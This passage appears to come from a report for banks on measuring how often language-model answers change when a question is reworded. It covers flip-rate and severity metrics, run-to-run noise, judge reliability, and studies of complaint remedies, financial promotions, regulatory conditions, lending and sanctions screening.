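To count directions, suppose that five of the 90 unanimous answers are wrong, and that in two of the ten split questions the seed happens to be one of the wordings that gets "$50". The results are then as follows:

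| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the seeds | 93 of 100 | 93% |
| Accuracy over all wordings | 930 of 1,000 | 93% |
| All-wordings accuracy | 85 of 100 | 85% |
| Right to wrong | 16 of 837 variants | 1.9% |
| Wrong to right | 16 of 63 variants | 25% |

Accuracy looks stable because the 16 losses cancel the 16 gains. The two directional rates differ widely only because the assistant got most of the seeds right, which leaves few variants in the second denominator.

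The any-flip rate also depends on how many wordings the tester tries, because an extra wording can create a disagreement but never remove one. If the tester had drawn only two of the ten wordings at random for each question, the expected any-flip rate would have been 3.6%, rising to 5.3% with three, 7.8% with five, and 10% with all ten. The expected pairwise rate is 3.6% in every case. Two any-flip rates are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number of wordings, and even when the rate is zero, an untried wording could still flip an answer.

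### Entropy, consistency and POSIX

Errica and colleagues propose two measures for applications that choose from a fixed list of labels. They call the first sensitivity:

*S* = −Σ *p*ₐ ln *p*ₐ / ln *C*

Here *p*ₐ is the average probability of label *a* across the rewordings, and *C* is the number of possible labels. If the tester sees only final answers, they can use the share of wordings that get each label instead of the probability. A question scores 0 if every wording gets the same label and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the possible labels. The 8–2 split scores 0.72 if there are two possible labels but only 0.28 if there are six, so a bank should compare scores only between tests that use the same list of labels.

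Sensitivity can show whether a model's errors come from the wording of the instructions or the difficulty of the task. The researchers tested four models, including Llama 3 70B, on five classification tasks, with 30 wordings of the instructions for each task, counting the original. Llama 3 70B was 57% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another and 63% accurate at sorting scientific papers into seven fields. Although these accuracies are similar, its sensitivity was 0.16 on the first task and 0.04 on the second. Better instructions might help with the first task but are less likely to help with the second, where the model made much the same mistakes regardless of the wording.

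Their second measure, consistency, compares two inputs, *x* and *x*′, that have the same correct label:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ₐ(*x*) − *p*ₐ(*x*′)|

If rewording the instructions splits the answers 8–2 for one customer who missed the two-day deadline and 5–5 for another, the consistency is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.7. Errica and colleagues read high consistency combined with some sensitivity as a sign that the instructions are at fault, because the rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, and low consistency as a sign that the model is. The formula compares only proportions, so two customers with the same 8–2 split have perfect consistency even if different rewordings caused the errors. A bank that records every reply can check whether the same instructions failed for both.

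Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, work with the model's probabilities instead of its answers. Their index asks how much the probability of a reply changes when another wording replaces the one that produced it:

ψ = 1/[*N*(*N* − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) |ln [*P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)]|

There are *N* wordings, *y*ⱼ is the reply to wording *x*ⱼ, and *L*ⱼ is the length of that reply in tokens.

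The index detects changes in probability that don't show up in the answers. Suppose two wordings both get "500", but its probability is 0.98 under one and 0.60 under the other. The flip rate is zero, while ψ is 0.49, which suggests that a third wording could change the answer. ψ can also be low when the answer flips. In the first section's example, "500" fell from 0.52 to 0.47 and "50" rose from 0.44 to 0.49. The answer changed, but ψ is only 0.10. The index measures how far the probabilities move, so it can't replace a flip rate.

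It also requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Testing ten wordings takes 90 cross-comparisons per question. Chatterjee and colleagues used it on eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Changes to the prompt's template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrases had the largest effect on most models' open-ended answers. This is a reason to test chat assistants with paraphrases as well as template changes.

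### When identical text gets different answers

Some of the disagreement between wordings would have occurred even if the wording had stayed the same. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models 16 times per condition at temperature zero, on tasks such as answering questions about banks' annual reports. Two small models produced identical output every time, but GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%). The test required every character to match, so it also counted differences that wouldn't matter to a customer. They cite work by Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation to the way servers process requests in batches, since the size of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic.

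Answers can vary more between repeated runs of the same prompt than between different prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that prompts explained 4% of the variation in how many ideas models produced, while repeated sampling from the same model explained 34%. For the originality of the ideas, prompts explained 36% and repeated sampling 11%. These were creative tasks, where variety is welcome, but a tester who runs each wording once also can't tell whether a difference came from the wording or from sampling.

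The remedy is to submit each wording several times, each time in a new conversation with response caching turned off. The tester then measures how often two runs of the same wording disagree, and how often two runs of different wordings disagree.

Subtracting the first figure from the second can badly understate the effect of wording. Suppose one wording gets the correct answer, "$500", in 60% of runs and another gets it in 40%, with "$50" the rest of the time. Two runs of the same wording disagree 48% of the time, and two runs of different wordings disagree 52% of the time. The difference is only four points, although the rewording changed the usual answer and cut the customer's chance of a correct one by 20 points. In general, if the two wordings get "$500" with probabilities *p* and *q*, subtraction gives (*p* − *q*)², and squaring a fraction makes it smaller. It is better to report how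 often each wording gets each answer.

Subtraction can also overstate the effect if the tester measures noise only on the seed. A clear seed might produce "$500" every time, while each variant produces it in 80% of runs. Two variants will then disagree 32% of the time, but so will two runs of the same variant. Subtracting the seed's zero noise would wrongly attribute all of this disagreement to differences between the variants.

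Noise and the effect of wording must also be measured over the same number of runs. Maiti and Chowdhury report how often three runs of the original instructions all agreed, but they compare wordings in pairs. For Llama 3 8B, the three runs did not all agree on a category for 12.2% of the items. When one run out of three differs, two of the three pairs disagree, so the pairwise noise is at least 8.1%. Two of the rewordings disagreed with the original on 8.1% and 6.1% of the items, which is no more than the noise. Only the third, at 17.3%, shows a clear effect of wording. For Qwen2.5 7B, each of the three rewordings disagreed with the original on about 5% of the items, well above the noise of roughly 2%.

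If a tester runs each wording only once, the measured effect of wording is best treated as an upper bound. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in correct answers into question difficulty, the effect of wording and run-to-run noise. With one run per wording, it could not separate the last two, so it describes its estimate for wording as an upper bound.

### Flips in each direction

Faghih and colleagues give the most detailed directional figures. They tested 13 models on questions from four benchmarks and set the models to give the most likely answer each time. One set of arithmetic problems had an average of about eight paraphrases per question. For factual questions, they accepted a grade only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 and for Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode on. Both models are now more than a year old.

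| Model and test | Right on seed | Right on every wording | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, obscure facts | 38.3% | 25.0% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1, common misconceptions | 76.3% | 58.5% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1, school arithmetic | 94.0% | 70.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, obscure facts | 3.8% | 0.8% | 40.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, common misconceptions | 81.8% | 69.8% | 4.4% | 20.0% |
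| Qwen3 32B, school arithmetic | 95.4% | 71.1% | 2.5% | 15.9% |

The directional rates here compare the answer to the seed with the most common answer across the wordings, not with the answer to each variant. For GPT-4.1 on school arithmetic, about 17 of 970 questions went from right to wrong and about 13 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, although about 30 questions changed.

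A majority vote is a lenient test because it ignores failures in a minority of wordings. A customer uses one wording and gets one answer, so a correct majority doesn't help if that wording fails. GPT-4.1 got 94% of the arithmetic seeds right but only 70% of the questions right in every wording, so at least 24% of the questions must have had mixed results. That is hard to reconcile with the any-flip rate of 15% in the paper's main results.

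Some of these flips probably came from faulty paraphrases. On the arithmetic problems, people agreed with the automatic checks for 92.4% of the pairs, and with eight paraphrases per question, even a small share of bad ones can affect many questions. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second checker, agreement rose to about 97.7%. The share of questions where the seed and the majority differed then fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but stayed at about 13% for the much weaker GPT-3.5. They conclude that the overall pattern holds under stricter checking, which is true, but a third to a half of the measured instability on this test disappeared for the best models.

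### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua and colleagues found newer models steadier than early studies had suggested, and they attribute much of the sensitivity reported in those studies to crude scoring. If the reference answer is "50 years", a scoring program may give "Fifty years" only half marks, so a prompt that leads the model to spell out numbers appears to make it less accurate. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when they scored the probabilities of the answer options. When an LLM judge compared the model's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

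Two older models showed a similar fall, so the steadier results come from better scoring as well as better models. A carefully written scoring program can also produce steady results. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program recognized equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's.

The objection is convincing for average accuracy, but it doesn't explain away answer flips. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, so crude scoring can't explain the flips they found. All 12 templates led to the same grade, right or wrong, for only 73% of the questions, and the other 27% had at least one flip. On one set of graduate-level science questions, 48% had a flip. The researchers take the 73% as evidence of stability, but a bank would see an any-flip rate of 27%. Wording alone doesn't account for that rate, since the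 mathematics templates also used different worked examples and the graders disagreed fairly often on one of the reading tasks.

Replacing a rigid program with an LLM judge also adds a second model that is sensitive to wording. In *FinReasoning*, a benchmark of financial research tasks, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used two judge models to score 19 models, including the judges themselves. They then reworded the judges' instructions and reordered the scoring criteria without changing what the criteria meant. Individual scores moved by up to about five points out of 100, but the ranking of the models barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.95. One judge was consistently more lenient. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such judges are reliable for ranking models but not for absolute scores.

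This is a smaller problem for Hua and colleagues, because their judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a known one, which is easier than grading the depth of an analysis. Its verdicts closely matched people's overall, and using a different judge model hardly changed the results on the one benchmark where they tried it. However, they didn't report any test with reworded judge instructions.

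A flip count is particularly vulnerable to a judge's mistakes. If an application answers all ten wordings of every question correctly, but the judge misgrades 2% of replies at random, the measured pairwise rate will be 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, and the measured any-flip rate will be about 18%, although the application never flipped. A bank can reduce these errors by having a program compare amounts and dates, using the judge only for claims that a program can't extract, and having a person check every flip the judge reports. It should also give the judge some identical replies, and repeat part of the grading with reworded instructions, to find out how many flips the judge creates.

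## Answer flips on compliance-relevant questions

A compliance-relevant question is one whose answer states or applies a legal or regulatory duty, right or limit, as the answer to the stolen-card question does. A bank should count flips on these questions separately, because some do far more harm than others. If an assistant tells a customer to bear a loss that the law puts on the bank, the customer may never claim the money. If it tells a branch employee that a $15,000 cash deposit needs no report, the bank could break the law by not filing one. Telling the employee to report a $1,500 deposit would only create unnecessary paperwork.

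A flip can also be unfair when neither answer is clearly wrong. Two customers with the same facts should get the same treatment, and a difference in wording is no reason to pay one and refuse the other. Priest cites an argument by Creel and Hellman that arbitrary decisions matter morally in themselves, especially when one system makes them at scale.

### Weighting flips by severity

To count harm as well as frequency, compliance staff can give each possible reply a weight. For the stolen-card question, the weights might look like this:

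| Reply | Likely harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Up to $500, depending on when the thief used the card" | None | 0 |
| "Please call us" | The customer has to ask again | 1 |
| "No more than $50" | The customer counts on a refund that may not come | 3 |
| "You must bear the whole loss" | The customer may give up money that the law protects | 10 |

The severity score is the average weight over all *n* wordings, where *a*ᵢ is the reply to wording *i*:

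severity score = Σ *w*(*a*ᵢ) / *n*

An assistant that flips less often can do more harm. Suppose one assistant answers eight of ten wordings correctly and says "$50" to the other two. Its pairwise flip rate is 0.36 and its severity score is 0.6. A second assistant answers nine correctly but responds to the tenth by telling the customer to bear the whole loss. Its pairwise flip rate is lower, at 0.20, but its severity score is higher, at 1.0.

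That ranking depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgment. Here it holds as long as the bank considers "You must bear the whole loss" more than twice as bad as "No more than $50". The bank should fix the weights before it sees any results, then check whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking. It should also publish the raw counts next to the score, because the score includes every wrong answer, whether or not the answer flipped. For example, an assistant that always answered "$50" would score 3.0 without flipping.

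To measure unequal treatment, the tester can average the difference in limits across every pair of wordings. With eight replies of $500 and two of $50, 16 of the 45 pairs differ by $450, so the average is $160. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it treats errors in both directions alike, so it can't replace the severity score.

### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest's study of consumer complaints gives the most detailed measurements of unequal treatment. Two language models rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The models were told to preserve every fact and change only the voice.

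Three systems then assigned remedies to the versions: no action, a non-monetary fix such as correcting a record, or money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each returned a single label and classified only the versions they had written. The third system, TypeSafe's Jev, returned a probability for each remedy and classified both sets. Priest converted Jev's probabilities into decisions using a threshold set so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model did on the same texts.

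These are the results for the 1,000 complaints that Priest held back for the main analysis:

| System | Versions awarded money | Chance that two versions differ on money | Complaints with mixed decisions on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4%, to match | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The third column gives the pairwise flip rate, and the last gives the any-flip rate over 36 wordings. GPT-4o-mini's pairwise rate of 3.8% is an average over all complaints, most of which were never likely to win money. When two versions of a complaint get different answers, exactly one has won money, so the chance that a given version wins and another does not is half of 3.8%, or 1.9%. Dividing this by the 8.6% of versions that won money gives about 22%, which is the chance that a complainant who was awarded money would have lost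 it by writing in another of the 36 styles. The figure is about 28% for GPT-5-mini and between 11% and 19% for Jev.

The average gaps between groups were much smaller. Versions in an older, college-educated or higher-status style got slightly more generous remedies, while the kind of place made no detectable difference. In the held-out sample, every gap in the share of complaints awarded money was within half a percentage point. The largest was GPT-4o-mini's gap between college and high-school styles, at 0.47 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83). When Priest added the 2,000 complaints from the exploratory stage, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high and low status was 0.84 points, with a confidence interval extending above one point, so half a point is not a firm upper limit.

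A model's answers can flip often even when the average gap between groups is small, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that, of 100 complaints, two win money only if written formally and two others only if written casually. The gap between formal and casual writers is zero, yet four of the 100 complainants would have got a different result by writing in the other style. A bank that tests only for group gaps will miss these flips.

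Priest also looked for what drives GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education and status groups. On a scale that counts each step from no action to money as one, the education gap was 0.032. Differences in vocabulary, grammar, politeness and similar features accounted for 0.014 of it, differences in organization for 0.010, and differences in content for only 0.002. The gap was larger where the style was easy to recognize. These are statistical associations, and a model scored most of the features, so they don't prove that politer wording causes a better remedy. The differences in GPT-4o-mini's answers also didn't seem to depend on it identifying the writer correctly. When asked, it labeled 96% of the versions "young", although half were in an older person's style.

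### Where the differences came from

Two versions of a complaint can get different remedies because of the writing style, the wording, the order of the options or noise between repeat runs. To separate these causes, Priest measured how far Jev's probabilities moved under each kind of change. The measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities, so a value of 0.02 means that two percentage points moved from some remedies to others. It was 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice and 0.058 when Priest reversed the order of the three options. It was 0.091 between two rewrites in the same style by different models, and 0.092 when the style differed as well. Changing the words therefore had a sizeable effect, and also changing the style added almost nothing to it.

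Jev scored each complaint 432 times: in 36 styles, from two rewriting models, with the options in six orders. From these scores Priest estimated how much of the variation within a complaint each source explained:

| Source of variation in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy | Share |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the version | 47% |
| The particular rewrite | 39% |
| Option order and repeat-run noise | 12% |
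| Writing style, where both models' rewrites show the same effect | 1.6% |

The 39% mostly reflects ordinary paraphrase. It may also include effects of style that appear in only one model's rewrites, because each model wrote just one version per style. Priest chose this analysis after seeing the main results. It covers only Jev, so the shares may differ for the GPT models.

The largest share matters for interpreting the flip rates above, because they compare only versions by the same model. They leave out any shift that one rewriting model causes across all 36 versions of a complaint. Two customers who write their complaints independently have no common author, so their chance of receiving different decisions could be higher than 2.6–6.3%.

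A system can also look fair across styles because its answers barely depend on the complaint's content. Priest tested for this with must-change relations on 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error and a dollar loss, and another turned the problem into the writer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the first edit than after the second, and Jev did so 72 to 78 points more often. On the scale of remedies, these edits shifted the three systems' answers by 49 to 387 times the largest gap between style groups, so the answers did depend on the facts. The multiples are less informative than they look because the edits were blunt, the group gaps were tiny, and the edits also changed how confident and coherent the writer seemed.

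Another edit multiplied every dollar amount by ten, or added a $2,000 loss if the complaint mentioned no amount. With this edit, the share of complaints that received an award from the GPT models rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. If a complaint already named an amount, increasing it doesn't make the bank any more at fault, so a bank that saw this effect in its own application should investigate.

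### Did the rewrites change the facts?

The flips would mean little if the rewrites had materially changed the complaints. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 audited a sample of the rewrites and flagged a material change in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, respectively. The sample covered 40 complaints. GPT-4o-mini had made the same decision on money for every version of half of these complaints, and its decision had varied between versions of the other half.

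Priest then removed every version that either auditor had flagged or that had a different dollar amount, which left about 30 of the 36 on average. GPT-4o-mini's pairwise flip rate in this sample fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%. The auditors had flagged 22% of the versions on which GPT-4o-mini gave a different decision from its usual one for that complaint, and 17% of the rest. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from rewording that didn't change the facts.

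The screen probably missed some changed facts, though. The auditors agreed on 84.5% of the rewrites, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.16, and they jointly flagged just 1.8%. They had caught 98–99% of the deliberate fact edits, but an invented bank error is much easier to spot than "the bank charged me twice" turning into "I think the bank charged me twice". With only 40 complaints, the results are also compatible with changed facts having caused up to nearly half of Jev's flips and up to about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's.

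### What the complaint study leaves out

Priest had no correct remedies to compare with, so the study can't show whether a flip denied money to someone who deserved it or gave money to someone who didn't, which a severity score would require. A language model also produced the styles meant to represent older or less educated writers, and real complainants' writing may differ more or less than these styles do. The GPT models are small and no longer current, and the study used a single prompt for the remedy decision.

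That prompt told the models that historically about 66% of complaints needed no action, 31% a non-monetary fix and 3% money, figures a bank might well copy into its own prompt. These percentages reflected how companies had responded to complaints, not what they owed. Such figures encourage a model to treat money as an unlikely answer, although the GPT models still awarded it three to four times as often as the prompt suggested.

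The percentages in the prompt could reduce or increase flips. Every differing pair includes one award, so the pairwise rate can never exceed twice the share of versions that win money. A prompt that makes awards rare therefore limits how many flips a tester can find. Without the percentages, more complaints might win money and more might flip. But the percentages might also push some strong claims down to the borderline, where wording determines the outcome, and removing them would then reduce flips. All of Priest's results depend on a prompt that includes the percentages. A bank can settle the question for its own application by running the test with and without them.

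Priest also tried rewriting all complaints in one standard style before the decision, which narrowed some gaps between groups but didn't make individual decisions measurably more stable.

### Financial promotions under broad principles

Many financial rules are broad standards rather than numerical limits like those in Regulation E. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tests whether an LLM judge can apply these two standards to cryptoasset promotions. The test set, Principle-Bench, has 168 scenarios: 100 originals, 30 paraphrases, 28 with inserted compliant-sounding statements, and 10 borderline cases.

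On the originals, the judge model, gpt-oss:120b, was right 96% of the time about whether a promotion was fair and clear and 74% of the time about the Consumer Duty. Its accuracy held up comparatively well on the paraphrases, which shared at most five content words with any of the example phrases in its prompt. A judge from another model family gave similar verdicts on the paraphrases, with a kappa of 0.86 for the fair-and-clear standard and 0.76 for the Consumer Duty. Three embedding-based methods were right only half the time on the originals, no better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

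The insertions had a very different effect. Sarkar added short statements typical of compliant promotions to promotions that still broke the rules. The judge's accuracy stayed at 92% under the fair-and-clear standard but fell from 74% to 27% under the Consumer Duty, because the judge gave the statements too much weight and passed promotions it should have stopped. These errors are serious under the severity weighting above, since the firm would go on to publish promotions that mislead customers.

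The 27% is consistent with 4 correct answers out of 15, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 52%. That whole interval is below the one for the originals, 62% to 87%, so the fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The paraphrase result rests on 30 scenarios over two standards, which is enough to rule out a collapse but not a flip rate of several percent. Sarkar also left out the 7–16% of originals for which the judge returned output that a program could not read, so the accuracy on the originals covers only the rest.

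The labels are a bigger concern because no outside expert checked them. Sarkar chose the intended verdict for each scenario, asked gpt-oss:120b to write a promotion to match, and treated that verdict as the right answer, without confirming that the promotion really broke the rule. Unlike paraphrases, the insertions also add new statements. Some assert facts about the customer, and a reviewer who believed them might reasonably change the verdict. The test relies on the assumption that such statements don't make a noncompliant promotion compliant. This is usually sound, but a compliance expert should confirm it case by case.

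Because gpt-oss:120b both wrote and judged the promotions, Sarkar compared its verdicts with those of the judge from the other model family. Their kappa on the altered Consumer Duty promotions was only 0.16, and Sarkar concludes that the weakness lies in the model rather than the test set. The low kappa shows that the two judged the same texts differently, but not that the other judge was right more often. They had already agreed only moderately on the original Consumer Duty scenarios, with a kappa of 0.49.

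Principle-Bench also illustrates why a bank should test the whole application. Sarkar tried a cheaper arrangement in which a keyword counter decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to the judge. On the altered promotions under the fair-and-clear standard, this arrangement got every verdict wrong. The counter's confidence was high on all of them, so none reached the judge, which on its own was right 92% of the time.

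### Rule conditions that call for judgment

Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can tell these two kinds of condition apart. The models labeled each condition as one that a fixed procedure can settle or one that needs judgment, but they didn't answer compliance questions.

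Rhodes had four models (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) label 832 items from six collections. The items include conditions from the EU's AI Act, guidance from the American broker regulator FINRA, and the rules for an AI agent that a lender had deployed. The models agreed almost perfectly on items chosen to be obvious, but disagreed on 65% of the conditions from the AI Act and 52% of those from FINRA.

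Rhodes then reworded the conditions in two ways. One language model wrote paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. Separately, a program put each condition into fixed, neutral templates, so no model could have changed the meaning. The table shows how often each model contradicted its own label. Conditions are "borderline" if the four models had disagreed on them and "clear" if all four had agreed.

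| Model | Paraphrase, borderline | Paraphrase, clear | Template, borderline | Template, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

Opus's answers flipped about five to seven times as often on borderline conditions as on clear ones. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because Opus gave the same label 99% of the time when Rhodes repeated the original test months later. The results for GPT-4o and Sonnet depend on the test method. GPT-4o was fairly stable under paraphrase, and the difference there between borderline and clear conditions could be chance, but it flipped on 44% of borderline conditions in the templates. Sonnet showed the reverse pattern.

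Rhodes has a plausible explanation for GPT-4o's results. On the regulatory texts, GPT-4o classified 190 of 231 conditions as needing judgment, and a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything has few chances to flip. The templates made its answers less uniform, so a bank that had tested only paraphrases would have mistaken that uniformity for stability.

Rhodes writes that every model became unstable under at least one method, but the figures for Llama don't support this. Llama flipped more often on clear conditions than on borderline ones in the templates, and the difference under paraphrase was small. The figures are any-flip rates, so the paraphrase and template columns are comparable only if both methods used the same number of variants. Conditions were classed as borderline because the models disagreed on them, so each model was probably unsure about some of them from the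 start.

The direction of the errors was also inconsistent. On the regulatory texts, GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four models, wrongly saying that a fixed check would do for only 1% of the conditions that needed judgment. On the lender's rules it did so for 71%, the highest rate. Rhodes suggests that the lender's rules look mechanical because they name database fields, such as one recording a customer's consent. Wrongly accepting a fixed check is the more dangerous error, because the firm then certifies compliance that nobody has assessed. The 71% comes from only 24 conditions, and a language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory texts, so GPT-4o's shift from most to least cautious is more reliable than the exact percentages.

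More detailed instructions reduced the disagreement but did not make the labels reliable. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the share of AI Act conditions in dispute fell from 65% to 34%. Across the two regulatory texts, the models newly agreed on 71 conditions, but the labels they agreed on were right only 58% of the time. With eight different but equally correct examples, the models came to agree on a partly different set of conditions and were right 76% of the time. Agreement between models or wordings is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

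### Which questions flip

Flips are concentrated in close cases in both Priest's and Rhodes's results. All of GPT-4o-mini's flips on money came from the 14.6% of complaints with mixed decisions, and within those complaints, two versions differed about 26% of the time. Rhodes found most of the instability in conditions on which models disagreed anyway. The near-ties described in the first section would produce this pattern.

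Principle-Bench fits this pattern less well. The judge was less accurate on the vaguer standard, but paraphrasing had little effect on either standard, and added content was what misled the judge. Only 10 scenarios were written to be borderline, too few to support a conclusion. The two judges agreed completely on the borderline scenarios about the Consumer Duty and only moderately on the others.

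Answers to legal questions can also change when the wording stays the same. An article in the *National Law Review* (2025) summarizes its author's tests of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which each legal task was run 1,000 times with identical text. Multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge got consistent answers 97–100% of the time, depending on the model. When the task was to apply legal principles to new facts, consistency fell to 17–61% for complex tasks and 62–92% for simpler ones. Part of the difference arises because a task with many parts has more chances for one of them to change. A tester who rewords a question that calls for legal analysis should still expect much more variation between identical runs than with a simple lookup, and needs more runs to measure the effect of wording.

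The stolen-card question contains both kinds of condition. Checking that five business days is more than two requires no judgment. But the bank can charge for the later withdrawals only if it establishes that earlier notice would have prevented them, which depends on evidence. A bank should therefore expect more flips on "Do I owe the $600 taken on the fourth day?" than on "Did I miss the deadline?"

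A single flip rate for a whole perturbation set can mislead because it depends on the share of borderline questions. Suppose an application flips on 5% of clear questions and 33% of borderline ones. The overall rate for the same application would be 7.8% if 10% of the questions were borderline, and 19% if half were. A bank should therefore report the two groups separately. Compliance staff should decide which questions are borderline before the test, because classifying them by whether models disagree would partly select for the instability being measured.

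### Lending and investment advice

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a loan request for $73,937 to pay for a vacation, which a model rejected in casual English and approved in formal English. The model warned about the applicant's priorities in the casual version but credited the applicant's financial strength in the formal one. The two versions weren't quite equivalent, because the formal one also said that the money would give the applicant's family a rest. In a separate comparison (*n* = 2,191), Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, favored flawless English over English with errors by 3.5 percentage points. Its written reasoning mentioned the quality of the language in only about 1% of cases, so a reviewer who read the reasoning would rarely have noticed the bias.

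Other lending studies look for gaps between groups rather than answer flips. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models applications for jobs, loans and medical priority that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a reliable difference. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, as much as any effect of race they measured. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), however, report in *MortarBench* systematic biases linked to non-English names when models handle mortgage applications. The tasks and models differ, so the studies don't directly contradict each other.

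Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their instructions, but only for hiring. Rewording appeared to reverse the comparison between Black and White applicants because the two groups in that test had different applications. When the researchers compared like with like, the effect almost disappeared. A bank can make the same mistake if it compares flip rates for two types of variant that come from different seed questions.

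Bakshi and colleagues repeated part of their investment-advice test with three other prompts. One told the model to act in the client's best interest, one had clients describe themselves, and one asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. The effect of changing the client's answer about risk stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original for every model. This supports their main finding, but the effect is averaged over 100 households, so it doesn't show whether each client would get the same advice under all four prompts.

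Stable advice is also less impressive if the model ignores most of the client's circumstances. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that models base investment advice mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and respond little to age, income or how soon the client will need the money. Suitability rules require an adviser to consider both willingness and ability to bear losses. Such a model could pass every paraphrase test and still give unsuitable advice, so the tester needs must-change relations for the other facts too. Sadhu and colleagues found a similar weakness in compliance tools, whose verdicts often stayed the same when the governing rule was deleted or altered.

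### Sanctions and money laundering

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) build must-change tests into a tool that sorts money-laundering alerts. The tool makes small, plausible edits to a case and checks that the recommendation and the stated reasons change together coherently.

In sanctions screening, the wording that varies is often a name. A bank must find a sanctioned customer however the name is spelled, so changing the spelling doesn't change the meaning. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, invented 12,200 customer records, 1,200 of which used the exact or altered names of people on the British and EU lists. A search program raised alerts for similar names, and three open models then decided whether to clear each alert or send it to an investigator.

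The largest failures occurred in the search, before any model read the case. The search found every listed person whose name matched exactly, but only 69% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding an embedding-based search raised this to 74%. Among the people the original search found, the models wrongly cleared 1.5–2.2%. One model treated small differences in the date of birth as proof of a different person, contrary to the bank's policy. Another treated names with reordered words or typing errors as different names. The third usually judged both the name and the date correctly but still cleared the customer.

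Huyut had planned to call a model safe if its miss rate was at most two percentage points higher than a simple rule's, with allowance for chance, and all three models passed. Huyut later found that a fault in the program that created the variants had given 21 of the listed customers dates of birth that really conflicted with the list. The rule had correctly cleared these customers, but the test had counted them as misses. When they were excluded, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed. Faulty variants usually make an application look less stable than it is, but here they made the models look safer than they were.

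Excluding the 21 faulty cases, the best model, Gemma 4 31B, missed 17 listed people and sent 7 innocent customers to an investigator, while the rule missed none and sent 298. The model would therefore save 291 unnecessary reviews but miss 17 people, or about 17 reviews saved for each person missed. A bank that considers a missed person more than 17 times as bad as an unnecessary review would do better with the rule. This ratio depends on the mix of customers, and nearly a tenth of Huyut's were on a list. Listed people are far rarer in a real bank, so the model would save many more reviews for each person it missed, and the bank would have to decide how many saved reviews could justify one breach of sanctions law.

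## Answer changes in analysts' work: sentiment, forecasts and filings

Analysts use language models to estimate next quarter's revenue and the tone of annual reports, often for hundreds of companies at once. No rule sets the correct answer for these tasks, as Regulation E does for the stolen-card question. These differences affect what a tester has to vary and how much harm a changed answer does.

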